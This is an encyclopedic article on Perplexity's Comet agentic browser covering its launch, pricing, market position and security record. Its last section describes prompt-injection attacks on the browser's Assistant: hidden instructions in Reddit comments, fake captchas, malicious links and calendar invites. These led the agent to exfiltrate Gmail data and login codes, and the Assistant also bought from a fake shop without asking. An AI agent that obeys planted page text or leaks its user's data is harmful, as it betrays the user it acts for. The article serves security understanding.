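# Perplexity's Comet browser: its launch, pricing, security record and dispute with Amazon

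## How Comet works and why Perplexity built it

Comet is a web browser from Perplexity, an AI search company in San Francisco, which released it for Windows and Mac computers on 9 July 2025. It looks and behaves much like Google Chrome but adds an optional AI agent called the Assistant, which sits beside the page. The Assistant can read the page, click on it, type into it and carry a task from one website to the next. Comet is called an agentic browser because its AI can act on websites as well as summarise them.

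Perplexity's first product, released in December 2022, was an answer engine, a search service that writes an answer with cited sources instead of listing links. Aravind Srinivas, the company's co-founder and chief executive, traced the citations to his doctoral years at Berkeley in a Stanford interview introduced by McDowell (2025). A sentence in an academic paper needs a source or it reads as opinion, and Srinivas wanted an AI that followed the same rule. Perplexity relied largely on other companies' language models, since training its own from scratch would have cost billions. It also relied on other companies to reach its users, and the browser was a way to reduce that dependence.

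### Why a search company wanted a browser

Most people search by typing into the box at the top of the browser, which sends their query to whichever search service the browser's maker has set as the default. Srinivas put this traffic at 15 billion queries a day in an interview with Forward Future. Anyone can change the default, but most people never do, so the browser's owner largely decides which search service they encounter first. Google owns both Chrome and Chrome's default search engine.

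Srinivas complained that contracts hold this arrangement in place. He told Heath (2025), in *Perplexity CEO on why the browser is AI's killer app*, an interview for The Verge's podcast, that Google makes sure Android phones ship with Chrome as the default, that Microsoft does the same with Edge on Windows laptops, and that manufacturers that depart from this lose a lot of money. These are a competitor's claims, and he made them while Perplexity was lobbying the US Department of Justice over its antitrust case against Google. Owning a browser doesn't solve this problem, because people still have to find Comet and install it. Srinivas conceded that distribution deals would be extremely hard to get. He planned to start with the 30 to 40 million people who already had Perplexity, and said that winning even 1% of Chrome's users would be a massive victory.

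Perplexity's second motive was to keep its existing users. By mid-2025 every large chatbot could search the web and cite its sources. In a talk on 16 June, transcribed in The Singju Post's *Perplexity’s Race to Build Agentic Search*, Srinivas admitted that ChatGPT had far wider distribution and said this was why he wanted to push the company towards the browser, its "big bet". He thought a browser was much harder to copy than another chat tool, and told Heath that users were also more likely to stay with it. That seems right, since switching browsers means moving bookmarks, extensions and a few dozen logins, while trying another chatbot only means opening a tab, but the same effort also discourages Chrome users from switching to Comet.

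Agents were another reason to build a browser. Perplexity already had a phone assistant, but Apple and Google limited what it could do. In *Can the Web Browser Be the Disruptor Yet Again?*, Siegler quotes Srinivas as saying that an outside company has no control over the operating system on iOS and Android, so its assistant can open another app but can't easily get information out of it. On the web, the same services are pages, and a browser can read any page that its user can.

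Perplexity also built Comet to collect data, and this motive caused trouble. On 23 April 2025 Srinivas said on TBPN, a technology talk show, "We wanna get data, even outside the app to better understand you," as quoted by Futurism. He listed purchases, hotels, restaurants and browsing. According to heise online's *Perplexity wants to know more about you than Google*, he reasoned that people mostly ask an AI about work, which reveals little about them personally. Brands might pay more to reach users whom Perplexity understood better. According to the summary in TBPN Digest's *Perplexity CEO Aravind Srinivas on the AI voice assistant race, Comet browser* (2025), he was talking about fuller profiles of Perplexity's own users. Futurism seems to have misread "outside the app" as tracking people who don't use Perplexity at all.

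The next day, Srinivas objected to the coverage in a post on X, reproduced in The Tech Outlook's *Perplexity CEO, Aravind Srinivas clarifies on reports*, and called a TechCrunch article "low effort clickbait". He wrote that the hosts had asked a hypothetical question about advertising, that an assistant needs memory and personalization with or without ads, and that every user would be able to opt out. His objection is fair about advertising, since he had told the same hosts that subscriptions were his main focus. But he didn't retract his comments about data in the post, and richer profiles were a reason for building Comet whether or not ads followed.

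TBPN Digest reports that Perplexity also planned to use the data to test and train models, a use that got less attention. When an agent fails at a task in the browser, it leaves a record of every step it took. Perplexity planned to turn these records into tests and material for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and reward.

### From Sidekick to the July launch

Perplexity first teased Comet in February 2025. Before developing it, Perplexity bought the browser company Sidekick, according to *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), a federal appeals court opinion from Amazon's later lawsuit over Comet. Forward Future reports that Perplexity built the browser in eight months. Comet runs on Chromium, the Google-led open-source code that also underlies Chrome, Edge and Brave, so Forward Future overstates when it says Perplexity built Comet "from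 scratch". Srinivas told Heath that he saw no need to reinvent Chromium's security or page rendering, and that he wanted an interface people already knew.

Even so, the work ran late. In April Srinivas said Comet should already have shipped, and blamed the delay on underestimating the job and trying to do too much at once. He set a new target of mid-May and missed that too.

PPC Land reported that the 9 July release of Comet went only to subscribers of Perplexity Max, the company's $200-a-month plan, and to a limited group from a waitlist. More invitations were to follow over the next few weeks, and a free release came later. IBM's *When my browser booked dinner and emailed my husband* quotes a LinkedIn post in which Srinivas compared the demand to the early days of Gmail.

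On that first day, Comet had Perplexity as its default search engine and the Assistant in a sidebar. It also ran Chrome extensions, as SiliconANGLE's *Perplexity introduces Comet browser with AI-powered automation tools* (2025) noted, and it had few problems with websites because they already supported Chromium. Heath imported his data and extensions from Chrome with one click. The search box accepted questions, site names and tasks. It returned a handful of links to someone who only wanted to reach a website and a written answer to someone with a question.

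Johnivan (2025), in *AI-Powered Browser Comet From Perplexity Launches 'To Amplify Our Intelligence'*, listed scheduling meetings, in-depth research and comparing product prices among the Assistant's other advertised features, and Tech Edition (2025) added booking a hotel, sending an email and buying things online. Srinivas said most early use was simpler. People opened the sidebar and asked the Assistant to do something with the page they were viewing, such as finding the moment in a long YouTube interview when the guest discussed a particular topic.

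### One shopping request, step by step

Shopping is the clearest example of how Comet works, partly because Amazon sued over it and the court had to establish which computer communicates with which. In an example from Srinivas, a user asks the Assistant to reorder a magnesium supplement that they often buy on Amazon. Smith's opinion and a brief it quotes from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla and others describe the following sequence.

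1. The user's browser requests a page from Amazon's server and displays it, as any browser would.
2. The user types the request into the sidebar. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the browser view and sends it from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, along with the request and, where it might help, some browsing history.
3. AI models on those servers work out what to do next and return an instruction, for instance to open the order history.
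4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser. The browser then asks Amazon for the next page, and the cycle starts again.

The loop runs until the supplement is in the basket or the order has gone through. Amazon's servers receive requests only from the customer's browser, never from Perplexity's servers, and Perplexity sees Amazon's pages only after they have reached the customer's screen. The Assistant may use more than screenshots to read a page, since Srinivas also told Heath about models that work from the DOM, the browser's internal outline of a page's buttons, fields and text.

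This division of labour is in tension with some of what Srinivas said about privacy. "Everything can live on the client side," he told Heath, meaning the user's own machine, but a few minutes later he said that "the frontier intelligence is all on the server side". Logins stay on the user's computer, but the picture of the page goes to Perplexity, including the user's order history if that is what the page shows. Srinivas said that the agent looks at such material only for the prompt that requires it, that Perplexity does not store a user's whole Amazon history, and that users can have their prompts deleted.

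Much of the Assistant's power comes from the user already being logged in. When someone signs in to a website, the site gives the browser a token, which the browser sends with every later request to identify the user's account. The Assistant works inside that browser, so it needs no password of its own. It can look at products and prices on a shop where the user has never signed in. If the user is signed in to Amazon, it can also reach past orders, saved addresses and a stored payment card. With webmail open in another tab, it can read the user's messages and send new ones in the user's name.

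Srinivas argued that this was also the safer way to build an agent. OpenAI's Operator, an earlier agent, recreated the user's apps on a remote server. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside services, passes login tokens between machines, which he considered riskier than leaving them in the browser. A person watching Comet can also see each click, stop the Assistant and finish the job by hand. The comparison has some merit, but it concerns where the credentials are kept. An agent that has its user's logins can still do anything the user can, even when a malicious page has tricked it.

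### How well it performed

Heath had been using Comet before the interview and described his results to Srinivas. The interview came out on 17 July, eight days after the launch. When he asked for the booking page of a specific flight, Comet found it and filled in some of the details, which was more than an ordinary chatbot would have done, but it did not book the flight. He then asked for a list of everyone who followed him on X and worked at Meta. Comet returned one name, though Heath knew there were many more. When he asked for his last interview with Perplexity's chief executive, Comet replied that it couldn't find it, but linked to that interview as a source. He called the product "a little brittle or unpredictable", but said he hadn't yet spent weeks with it.

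Srinivas didn't really dispute this. He said that the uses Perplexity advertised should mostly work, though not every time, and that tasks of around 15 minutes were still beyond Comet. He gave the example of a recruiting job in which Comet would list the engineers who studied at Stanford and have worked at Anthropic, put them in a spreadsheet, find their email addresses and draft a personal note to each. Comet could do parts of this job, and he expected it to do all of it within six months to a year.

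A benchmark published in August 2026 gives a better estimate of Comet's success rate than three anecdotes can, although it tested Comet in November and December 2025. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CAP*, built 420 tasks across 108 live websites and ran the agents on 198 of the tasks. A typical task spans three sites and requires about seven fiddly operations, such as setting a date range or dragging a map, and about four visual readings, such as taking a value off a chart. The agent needs the results from each site for the next step. The prompts state the user's goal, and the agent has to work out the clicks. One task asks for help with a film script about AI ethics. The agent has to find five well-rated science-fiction films on IMDb, look up how Letterboxd reviewers describe their storytelling, find related novels on Goodreads and highly cited papers on Semantic Scholar, and finally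 find long analysis videos on YouTube.

| System | Full success | Partial completion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human baseline | 10.0% | 35.0% |
| Manus | 8.0% | 23.0% |
| Fellou | 7.0% | 24.0% |
| Comet | 6.0% | 48.0% |
| Genspark | 5.0% | 16.0% |
| Browser-Use with Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 5.0% | 21.0% |
| Dia | 4.0% | 19.0% |
| Browser-Use with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.9% | 25.0% |
| Browser-Use with GPT-5 | 2.0% | 15.0% |

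Comet did about twice as much of the work as any other agent but finished fewer tasks than Manus, mostly because of how the tasks are scored. An AI judge breaks each task into a tree of yes-or-no checks and grades the agent's answer against them. Some checks are critical, and failing one sets its whole branch to zero, though the other branches still count towards the partial score. Full success requires passing every check. Suppose an agent does the film task perfectly except that one YouTube video is 12 minutes long when the task asked for more than 15. If the five steps count equally, the agent scores 80% for partial completion and zero for full success.

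Small failure rates compound quickly under a rule like that. Comet passed 67% of the checks on operations and 58% of those on visual reading. If passes were randomly distributed, it would get a perfect result less than 1% of the time on a task with seven operations checks and four visual ones. Even an agent that passed 95% of its checks would complete only about 57% of such tasks. Comet's actual rate is higher than the estimate, presumably because failures cluster in the harder tasks.

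Xu and colleagues also suggest an explanation specific to Comet, whose answers averaged 104,000 tokens (word fragments), compared with roughly 3,000 to 8,000 for most of the others. The researchers suspect that Comet gets the intermediate steps right but fails to combine them into an answer that meets every requirement. This fits the results, but a very long answer may also give the judge more to credit, since the human answers were the next longest and received the next-highest partial score.

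Comet fully completed about 12 of the 198 tasks and Manus about 16, a gap within the spread between repeated runs. Comet's lead on partial completion is more reliable, at least over the human baseline and the DeepSeek agent. The benchmark's makers rescored those three with four other AI models as judge, and Comet came first every time. The human baseline also calls for caution, because it came from twelve computer science graduate students who had an hour for each task but used about 16 minutes on average. When they failed, it was usually because they overlooked one requirement in a long list. Several of the benchmark's authors worked or interned at FellouAI, whose own browser agent is in the table, but a bias towards Fellou is unlikely to explain Comet's lead.

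A larger limitation for judging Comet is that CAP doesn't test the jobs for which being logged in matters most. Xu and colleagues excluded real purchases, sending email and websites that require a login, for safety and repeatability.

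## Pricing, the free release and the competition with Chrome

In July 2025, anyone who wanted Comet had to pay $200 a month for Perplexity Max or wait for an invitation. Twelve weeks later, the browser was free to download. By mid-2026, Perplexity's free plan no longer included the Assistant's ability to act on websites, and by September paying subscribers were complaining that they needed extra credits to use it.

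### From $200 a month to free

The first cheap way to get Comet came in September 2025, when PayPal and its payment app Venmo offered their users a free year of Perplexity Pro, which normally costs $20 a month or $200 a year. According to Washington and Lee University's *PayPal, Venmo Users Can Get Perplexity Pro, Comet Browser Access for Free* (2025), the offer included Comet, which was otherwise still limited to Max subscribers and people with invitations.

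On 2 October Perplexity made Comet free worldwide for Windows and Mac. The company promised to keep it free forever, according to Hart's *Perplexity's AI Browser Comet Now Free to All Users*. Free users got the sidebar Assistant, which could summarise a page, compare information across tabs, sort tabs by category, fill in forms, schedule meetings and make purchases. Thurrott's *Perplexity’s Comet AI Browser is Now Free With Usage Limits* noted that free use had limits.

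Two newer tools remained limited to paying subscribers. Background Assistants work on several tasks at once while the user does something else. The Email Assistant drafts replies or arranges meetings when the user copies it into an email thread. Business Today's *Perplexity opens Comet Browser to all users* (2025) listed Background Assistants as a Max feature, and PPC Land listed the Email Assistant as one. Thurrott wrote that Pro subscribers had both, which looks like a mistake.

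The phone versions took longer. Perplexity released Comet for Android on 20 November 2025, and its spokesperson Beejoli Shah told Bloomberg Government's *Perplexity Debuts AI Browser on Mobile, Extending Google Rivalry* (2025) that the iPhone app would follow "any day now". It came out almost four months later, on 18 March 2026, after a final one-week delay reported in eWeek's *Comet Hits iOS* (2026). Both apps are free, as Engadget's *Perplexity's Comet AI browser is now available for iPhones* confirmed, and a user can start a search on one device and continue it on another. Shah also said that many phone makers and wireless carriers had asked to include Comet on their devices. Such deals would matter more than the apps, since Srinivas had called them extremely hard to get.

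### How a free browser could earn money

Most browsers make their money from search advertising. Google shows ads beside its results and, according to PPC Land, pays device manufacturers and other browser makers $26 billion a year to be the default search engine. Perplexity owns both its browser and its search service, so it could keep all of any advertising revenue that Comet's searches might generate.

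Perplexity has tried selling ads. It announced sponsored questions in November 2024 and later talked of using people's browsing to make ads "hyper personalized". Its head of advertising left in August 2025 after nine months, and Sacra's *Perplexity Computer vs Claude Cowork* reports that the company shelved ads in February 2026. A month later, on the day of the iPhone release, MacRumors (2026) wrote that Perplexity collects browsing and search history from Comet to build ad-targeting profiles. Both reports can be true, because a company can stop selling ads but keep the data and the right to use it later.

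That leaves subscriptions and credits. Sacra estimates that Perplexity reached $500 million in annualized revenue in April 2026, after a 50% jump in March. It attributes the jump to Computer, a separate Perplexity agent that runs in the cloud and produces work such as reports, slide decks and small apps. On this model, the free browser is mainly a way to find customers who get used to the Assistant, run into a limit and pay for more.

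The more free users rely on the Assistant, the more they cost Perplexity, because each step it takes uses AI models on the company's servers. An ordinary Google search costs far less to serve and may bring in an ad click. Perplexity therefore had a reason from the start to limit how many actions the Assistant could take, whatever it charged for the browser.

Comet Plus, a news subscription at $5 a month, was another possible source of income, although Perplexity planned to give most of the money to publishers. The company announced it in August 2025 and included it in Pro and Max. The first publishers were CNN, Condé Nast, The Washington Post, the Los Angeles Times, Fortune, Le Monde and Le Figaro. Condé Nast had earlier sent Perplexity a cease-and-desist letter over the use of its content.

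Axios' *Perplexity says it will give publishers 80% cut* (2025) reports that publishers get 80% of the subscription revenue and Perplexity keeps 20% for computing costs. Perplexity initially set aside $42.5 million from Pro, Max and Comet Plus sales, and each publisher's share depends on how much traffic its work attracts. Three kinds of traffic count, according to *Perplexity’s new subscription pays publishers for AI traffic, not just clicks*, an item in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter: a person visiting the article, a Perplexity answer citing it, and an agent using it during a task. Paying for the last two is new, because a publisher normally earns nothing when an AI reads an article and the user never opens it.

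The $42.5 million pool was generous compared with what the subscription could bring in. A standalone subscriber yields $4 a month for publishers, or $48 a year, so it would take about 885,000 of them to match the pool in a year. It seems unlikely that so many people would pay separately for something that comes with Pro.

It is unclear whether Comet Plus still runs. eesel AI's *Perplexity Comet pricing in 2026*, a software vendor's blog post, still listed it at $5 and advised most people to skip it because the selection was narrow. But Perplexity's help pages on its plans don't list Comet Plus among the benefits of Pro or Max, though both are supposed to include it.

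### The $34.5 billion bid for Chrome

In August 2025 Perplexity offered Google $34.5 billion for Chrome. Perplexity was valued at about $18 billion, so it could not have funded the purchase itself. It said that several investors, including large venture capital funds, had agreed to finance the full amount.

Google had not put Chrome up for sale when Perplexity made its offer, but Judge Amit Mehta was deciding whether to order a sale. He had found that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and the US Department of Justice wanted the sale of Chrome to be part of the remedy.

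Jessica Chan, who runs Perplexity's publisher partnerships, told Axios that the offer for Chrome was a "very serious bid" and that the company would keep Chromium open source. Her claim is plausible because a judge considering whether to order a sale would want to know that a buyer exists, and Perplexity had named a price and addressed concerns about Chromium's future. Buying Chrome would also have immediately solved Perplexity's distribution problem.

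Perplexity may have bid for Chrome partly for publicity. The offer cost it almost nothing and put its name beside Google's in headlines around the world, a month after it had launched a Chrome competitor. It would have had to produce the money only if Mehta ordered a sale and Google then accepted its price. Perplexity probably would have liked to own Chrome too, but it must have known that the bid was worth making even if it failed.

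The financing for Perplexity's bid was never tested, because on 2 September Mehta refused to order a sale of Chrome. He barred Google from making exclusive search distribution agreements and required it to share some data with competitors. This was a better result for Perplexity than losing the bid suggests, since exclusive contracts were close to what Srinivas had been complaining about. But phone makers that are free to choose another default still need a reason to choose Comet.

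### Rival AI browsers

Perplexity had little head start on its competitors. The Browser Company released Dia, another browser with built-in AI, in June 2025, a month before Comet. During the year, Google added its Gemini models to Chrome and Microsoft added Copilot to Edge. On 26 August, Anthropic began testing Claude for Chrome, an extension that adds an agent to the user's existing browser.

OpenAI followed in October 2025 with ChatGPT Atlas, a browser built around its chatbot. Atlas competed with Comet for people willing to change browsers, and OpenAI could advertise it to a much larger audience. OpenAI later folded Atlas into a single desktop app, which suggests that it was hard to persuade people to adopt a standalone AI browser even with that advantage.

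Gemini in Chrome and the Claude extension are probably the greater threat to Comet. Most people have no need to switch browsers if they can use an agent in Chrome, so Comet has to be enough better than Chrome to justify switching.

### How many people use Comet

Perplexity has disclosed more about demand for Comet than about its use. In October 2025 it said that "millions" had joined the waitlist, but PPC Land's account of the announcement includes no figures for downloads or weekly users. Joining a waitlist is free and takes a few seconds, so the waitlist figure does not measure either.

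| Figure | Date | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Millions" | October 2025 | People who had joined Comet's waitlist |
| 22 million | July 2025 | Active users of Perplexity as a whole |
| 780 million a month | May 2025 | Queries to Perplexity, before Comet existed |
| About 67% | October 2025 | Chrome's share of the browser market |

The 22 million comes from IBM and the other three figures from PPC Land. None of them is Comet's market share, but they give a rough idea of its scale. Chrome has roughly three billion users, so the 1% that Srinivas said would be a massive victory is about 30 million people, more than IBM's figure for all Perplexity users when Comet came out.

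Perplexity also said that people asked between 6 and 18 times as many questions on their first day with Comet as before. This is a weak sign of lasting use, because the early users had paid $200 or queued for an invitation, and most people experiment with a new product on the first day. Comet also sends searches to Perplexity by default, so some of the new questions presumably replaced Google searches, which is good for Perplexity but doesn't mean people had become more curious.

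*The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents: Early Evidence from Perplexity* (2025) is much more informative about what people do with the Assistant. Jeremy Yang of Harvard wrote it with five Perplexity employees, including co-founders Denis Yarats and Johnny Ho. They analysed hundreds of millions of anonymized interactions with Comet and picked out the "agentic" queries, in which the AI takes an action for the user as well as answering. They sorted these queries into topics, subtopics and 90 tasks.

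Productivity and learning accounted for 57% of agentic queries. The two largest subtopics, online courses and shopping for goods, made up 22%, and the ten most common tasks made up 55%. Personal use accounted for 55% of queries, work for 30% and education for 16%. People who got Comet earlier were more likely to use the agent, as were people in richer and better-educated countries and those in fields such as technology, finance, marketing and academia. Users mostly kept to the same kinds of task in the short run but moved towards more intellectual ones over time.

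The study's ties to Perplexity matter because outsiders can't check the logs. Still, Perplexity is unlikely to have chosen these findings to flatter itself, since they describe a fairly narrow group of users repeating a few kinds of task. The study can't establish how many people use Comet, because its main results are shares and ratios that could be the same for 200,000 users or 20 million. It also predates the 2026 price changes, which altered who could use the agent.

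### Comet Enterprise

Businesses were a more promising group to charge. Perplexity had offered Comet to Enterprise Pro customers since August 2025, according to TestingCatalog's *Perplexity launches Comet Enterprise with advanced security* (2026). The company launched a fuller version, Comet Enterprise, on 17 March 2026, in an announcement reproduced by SQ Magazine.

The enterprise version mainly adds controls for the IT department. Administrators can install Comet on company computers without the employee doing anything, apply more than 500 browser policies, restrict the agent to approved websites and require approval for certain actions. Morales writes in *Comet for Enterprise*, a Perplexity help page, that the company doesn't train models on enterprise data. Detailed audit logs require at least 50 Enterprise Pro seats or one seat on the more expensive Enterprise Max plan.

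Businesses worried about an agent with access to their email and documents could also add outside security software. Under a partnership announced on 11 March, CrowdStrike (2026) offers its Falcon software as an option within Comet Enterprise to block malicious sites and control where company data goes.

SQ Magazine names Fortune, the consultancy AlixPartners and Amazon's cloud division AWS among the early adopters. AWS is a surprising one, because Amazon was suing Perplexity over Comet's shopping. In Perplexity's example, a manager at the hotel company Atrium Hospitality uses Comet to gather information from the separate systems of several hotel brands and draft an analysis before the morning revenue call. This is a sensible use for a browser agent, because the systems aren't connected but the manager can log in to all of them.

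Perplexity's plan comparison confirms the reported price of Enterprise Pro, which starts at $40 per seat per month or $400 per year. It also shows who could use the browser agent in mid-2026. The table below combines that comparison with the credit allowances on Perplexity's help pages and Sacra's price for Enterprise Max.

| Plan | Monthly price | Browser agent queries | Computer credits per month |
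| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free | $0 | None | None |
| Pro | $20 | Limited, "average use" | None after a one-time bonus |
| Max | $200 | Limited, "advanced use" | 10,000 |
| Enterprise Pro | From $40 a seat | 80 a month | 500 |
| Enterprise Max | $325 a seat | 800 a month | 15,000 |

An employee on the Enterprise Pro plan therefore got about four agent requests per working day, enough for the morning revenue call but too few to change much about how they worked.

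### Browser control moves to Computer credits

Free users had already lost the agent by then, and over the summer paying customers began to report that they had lost it too. In a Reddit thread quoted by The AI Downside's *‘Comet Has Been Gutted’* (2026), a user wrote on 20 August 2026 that using the agentic browser now required Computer and its "very expensive credits". This is weak evidence, because it is one angry subscriber's post, quoted by a site that collects complaints. On 15 September, Cubbins (2026), in *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason*, also reported that Perplexity had locked Comet's browser control behind Computer credits, and described a backlash among Pro subscribers.

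Perplexity's own pages don't quite confirm this. On its credits page, Perplexity describes Computer as the only thing that uses credits and doesn't mention Comet. On its Max page, it still promises the highest weekly limit on browser agent queries, as if these had a separate allowance. Most likely, Perplexity moved browser control into Computer and didn't update the Max page. In that case the credits page is correct, but a Comet subscriber could easily read it without realising that the browser's main feature now costs extra.

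The extra cost is hard to work out because Perplexity gives two different figures for a light task on the same page. The summary at the top lists 15 to 70 credits, and the table below it lists 100 to 350. At Perplexity's price of $1 per 100 credits, a Pro subscriber who ran 30 light tasks a month would pay between $4.50 and $21 on the first estimate and between $30 and $105 on the second, on top of the $20 subscription. The table's examples are research and summaries, so the cost of having Comet reorder a supplement could differ from both estimates. Max subscribers are better protected, since their 10,000 monthly credits are worth $100 and would cover at least 28 light tasks at the highest rate.

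Comet is still free to download and use for browsing, so Perplexity can say that it has kept its promise. But in October 2025 the free version also included an agent that could, within limits, fill in forms and buy things for the user, which was the main reason to choose Comet over Chrome. The free version no longer includes the agent. It is a Chromium browser with an answer engine, and Chrome now has its own AI. Anyone who took "free forever" to include the agent has a fair complaint.

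Paid Pro plans have included a weekly allowance of Computer use since 9 November 2026, according to a timeline in *Perplexity Computer, Going Into 2027* (Karo, 2026), a review by a near-daily user of Computer. If browser control counts towards this allowance, Pro subscribers can again use the agent without buying credits until the week's allowance runs out.

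## Prompt injection and privacy problems

The Assistant is useful because it works in a browser where its user is already signed in. Security researchers started attacking this setup before Comet launched. Most of their attacks use prompt injection, in which someone plants text in content that an AI will read, and the AI follows it as if its user had written it. An attacker who can get text in front of the Assistant doesn't need a password.

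### Why being logged in matters

When a user asks the Assistant to summarise a page, the AI model receives the request and the page together as text, and it can't reliably distinguish instructions from the content it is meant to summarise. An attacker can exploit this by hiding instructions in white text on a white background on their own website, or by posting them as a comment on someone else's.

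Ordinary browsers contain hostile pages with the same-origin policy, a rule that stops code on one site from reading another site's data. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines an origin by the scheme (http or https), host name and port number in a page's address. If any of these differs between two pages, the browser refuses access. The policy dates from 1995 and lets people safely keep a dubious site open in one tab and their bank in another.

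However, the policy restricts only code, so a user may still copy an account number from the bank's page and paste it into a form elsewhere. The Assistant can do the same on the user's behalf, because it can read one page, keep the contents in its working history, and type them into another page. An instruction planted on the second page can therefore make the Assistant disclose data from the first, even though no code has passed between them.

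A University of Washington team examined seven agentic browsers and presented its results in April 2026. It carried out a working attack on ChatGPT Atlas and found the conditions for similar attacks in Comet, Chrome with Gemini and Claude for Chrome. Browsers that gave their agents fewer permissions were generally safer, and the least risky, Firefox's AI Mode, also had the fewest capabilities. Much of Comet's exposure thus comes from the permissions that make it useful. Perplexity and OpenAI both declined the team's report.

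### The attacks of 2025

Perplexity knew about the problem before it released Comet. In April 2025 the security firm Trail of Bits tested the browser at the company's request. The firm's *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes four techniques: misleading instructions on how to summarise a page, fake security checks, fake system messages and fake requests from the user. The testers used these to build several attacks. In each, the user asked for a summary of a page that the attacker controlled, and the Assistant sent the user's Gmail messages to the attacker.

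One of the attacks, a fake warning, worked only because the testers had misspelled some words. When they corrected the spelling, the agent recognised the warning as a fraud. Its resistance seems to have depended on incidental details of wording, which makes it too unreliable to protect a user's email. Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, said the audit had helped the company find and close these gaps before launch.

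On 25 July, sixteen days after the launch, the browser company Brave reported a similar flaw that was still open. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes a test in which they hid instructions in a Reddit comment. When a user opened the discussion and clicked the button to summarise the page, the Assistant looked up the user's email address in their Perplexity account, triggered a one-time login code, read the code in the user's Gmail and posted both as a reply on Reddit. An attacker could then take over the Perplexity account without the user doing anything beyond the first click.

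Perplexity acknowledged the report within two days and made a first fix, which Brave found incomplete the next day. By 13 August the flaw appeared to be gone, and Brave published its findings on 20 August. It later added that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack. Brave had a commercial reason to publicise a rival's flaw, since it was building its own browsing agent, but its finding is credible because Trail of Bits had found much the same weakness while working for Perplexity.

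Guardio, a company that sells protection against online scams, published three tests of Comet the same month. Two of them involved no prompt injection. For *Scamlexity*, Guardio built a fake Walmart shop and told the Assistant to buy an Apple Watch. On some runs it refused or asked the user to complete the checkout. On others it filled in the saved address and card details and placed the order without asking. Guardio doesn't report how many runs ended each way, so the test shows that Comet could buy from a fake shop but not how often it would.

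In the second test, the researchers sent an email that claimed to come from a Wells Fargo investment manager and linked to a real phishing page. The Assistant listed the email as a task from the bank, opened the link and prompted the user to enter their login details. The user never saw the sender's suspicious address. The third test did use prompt injection. Invisible text beside a fake captcha led the Assistant to click a button, which downloaded a file. The file was harmless, but a real attacker could have used malware. Guardio does not mention a reply from Perplexity.

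Filtering out hidden instructions can't solve the problem found in the first two tests. The fake shop was simply a fraud, with nothing on it addressed to an AI, and the Assistant sometimes missed signs that a careful shopper would have noticed.

In October LayerX, an Israeli security firm, described an attack it called CometJacking, which required only that the user open a malicious link. Comet allowed a web address to include a question for the Assistant, so an attacker could use the link to make the Assistant collect user data from its memory or from connected services such as Gmail, and send it to an outside server. Perplexity had a check to stop sensitive data from leaving, but it missed data that the Assistant had first converted into another format. LayerX took emails and calendar invitations this way.

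LayerX had told Perplexity about the flaw on 27 August. By LayerX's account, Perplexity replied that it could not identify any security impact and marked the report "Not Applicable". After publication, a Perplexity spokesperson gave Time a different account (Perrigo, 2025, *Why AI Browsers Like Perplexity's Comet Could Make the Web Riskier*). The spokesperson said that the report was poorly worded, that LayerX hadn't answered requests for clarification, that Perplexity "later identified the issue independently and patched it", and that nobody had exploited the flaw.

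Both accounts could be true, since a confusing report is easy to dismiss by mistake. But Perplexity's version doesn't reflect very well on the company either, because it had rejected a report of a flaw that it later considered serious enough to fix, and Time quotes no evidence for the claim that nobody had exploited the flaw.

Later in October Brave described two further flaws in AI browsers. Willison (2025), an independent developer, noted that it was unclear whether the companies had fixed either, and called himself "deeply skeptical of the browser agents category as a whole". In March 2026 the security firm Zenity showed that a calendar invitation could lead Comet to leak files from the user's computer. As with Brave's earlier report, Perplexity's first fix was not enough. According to VPNCentral's *Perplexity Comet flaw let a calendar invite steer the AI browser*, the company blocked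 the agent from opening local files, then had to issue a second patch because the block could be bypassed.

### Two assessments in 2026

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the public documentation of 30 AI agents. It rated their autonomy from L1, where the user directs the work, to L5, where the user only observes. Comet was rated L4 to L5, the highest rating in the index and one it described as typical of browser agents. The index found no safety evaluations specific to Comet, no outside testing and no containment measures beyond prompt injection defences.

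Comet was one of the 23 agents, out of 30, for which the index found no public information on third-party testing. However, Trail of Bits had tested Comet for Perplexity in April 2025. The index missed this because it covers documents available by 31 December 2025, and Trail of Bits didn't publish the results until February 2026.

Staufer and colleagues also wrote that users cannot intervene while Comet carries out a task. This seems too strong, since Srinivas had said that users can watch the clicks and stop the Assistant, and Guardio saw it hand a checkout back to the user. The index's researchers worked from documents and did not test how the agents behaved.

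Wang and colleagues tested Comet on a small scale in June 2026. In each trial, the Assistant first handled a task on a page containing private information, such as a bank account or an insurance policy. It then did an ordinary task, such as posting a comment, on a public page where the researchers had planted an instruction to reveal that information. They tried each combination of ten kinds of private page and five kinds of public page three times with each of three AI models, for 450 runs in all. They counted a leak only if the Assistant wrote exactly the data the instruction requested.

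Comet leaked the data in about 64% of the runs. The rate varied little by model, from 61% to 67%, but much more by type of page. On imitation Google Forms, where the attacker writes the whole form, Comet leaked the data in 87 of 90 runs. On imitations of X, Discord, GitHub and Reddit, where an attacker might control only a post or a comment, the rate was about 56%.

These rates don't predict what ordinary users would experience. The pages were synthetic, every second page contained an attack, and the private data was already in the agent's working history. But the attacks were fairly simple, and the researchers wrote them by hand without refining them against Comet. Comet did no worse than its best-known rival, ChatGPT Atlas, which leaked data in 66% of its 150 runs.

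### Perplexity's detector and its false alarms

Perplexity's main published defence is BrowseSafe, which checks a page for injected instructions before the agent uses it. Srinivas announced it on 3 December 2025 in a post, quoted by New Indian, saying that the company had adapted an open AI model to scan a page's code before the user asks the Assistant for anything. Perplexity also limits the permissions of the agent's tools by default and requires the user to confirm sensitive actions, according to TechDefused's *Perplexity launches BrowseSafe benchmark for safer AI browsing*.

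The first version had clear weaknesses. The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes* reports that attacks in several languages cut the detection rate to 76%, because many models relied too heavily on English trigger phrases. Three pieces of harmless text that resembled instructions were enough to lower accuracy.

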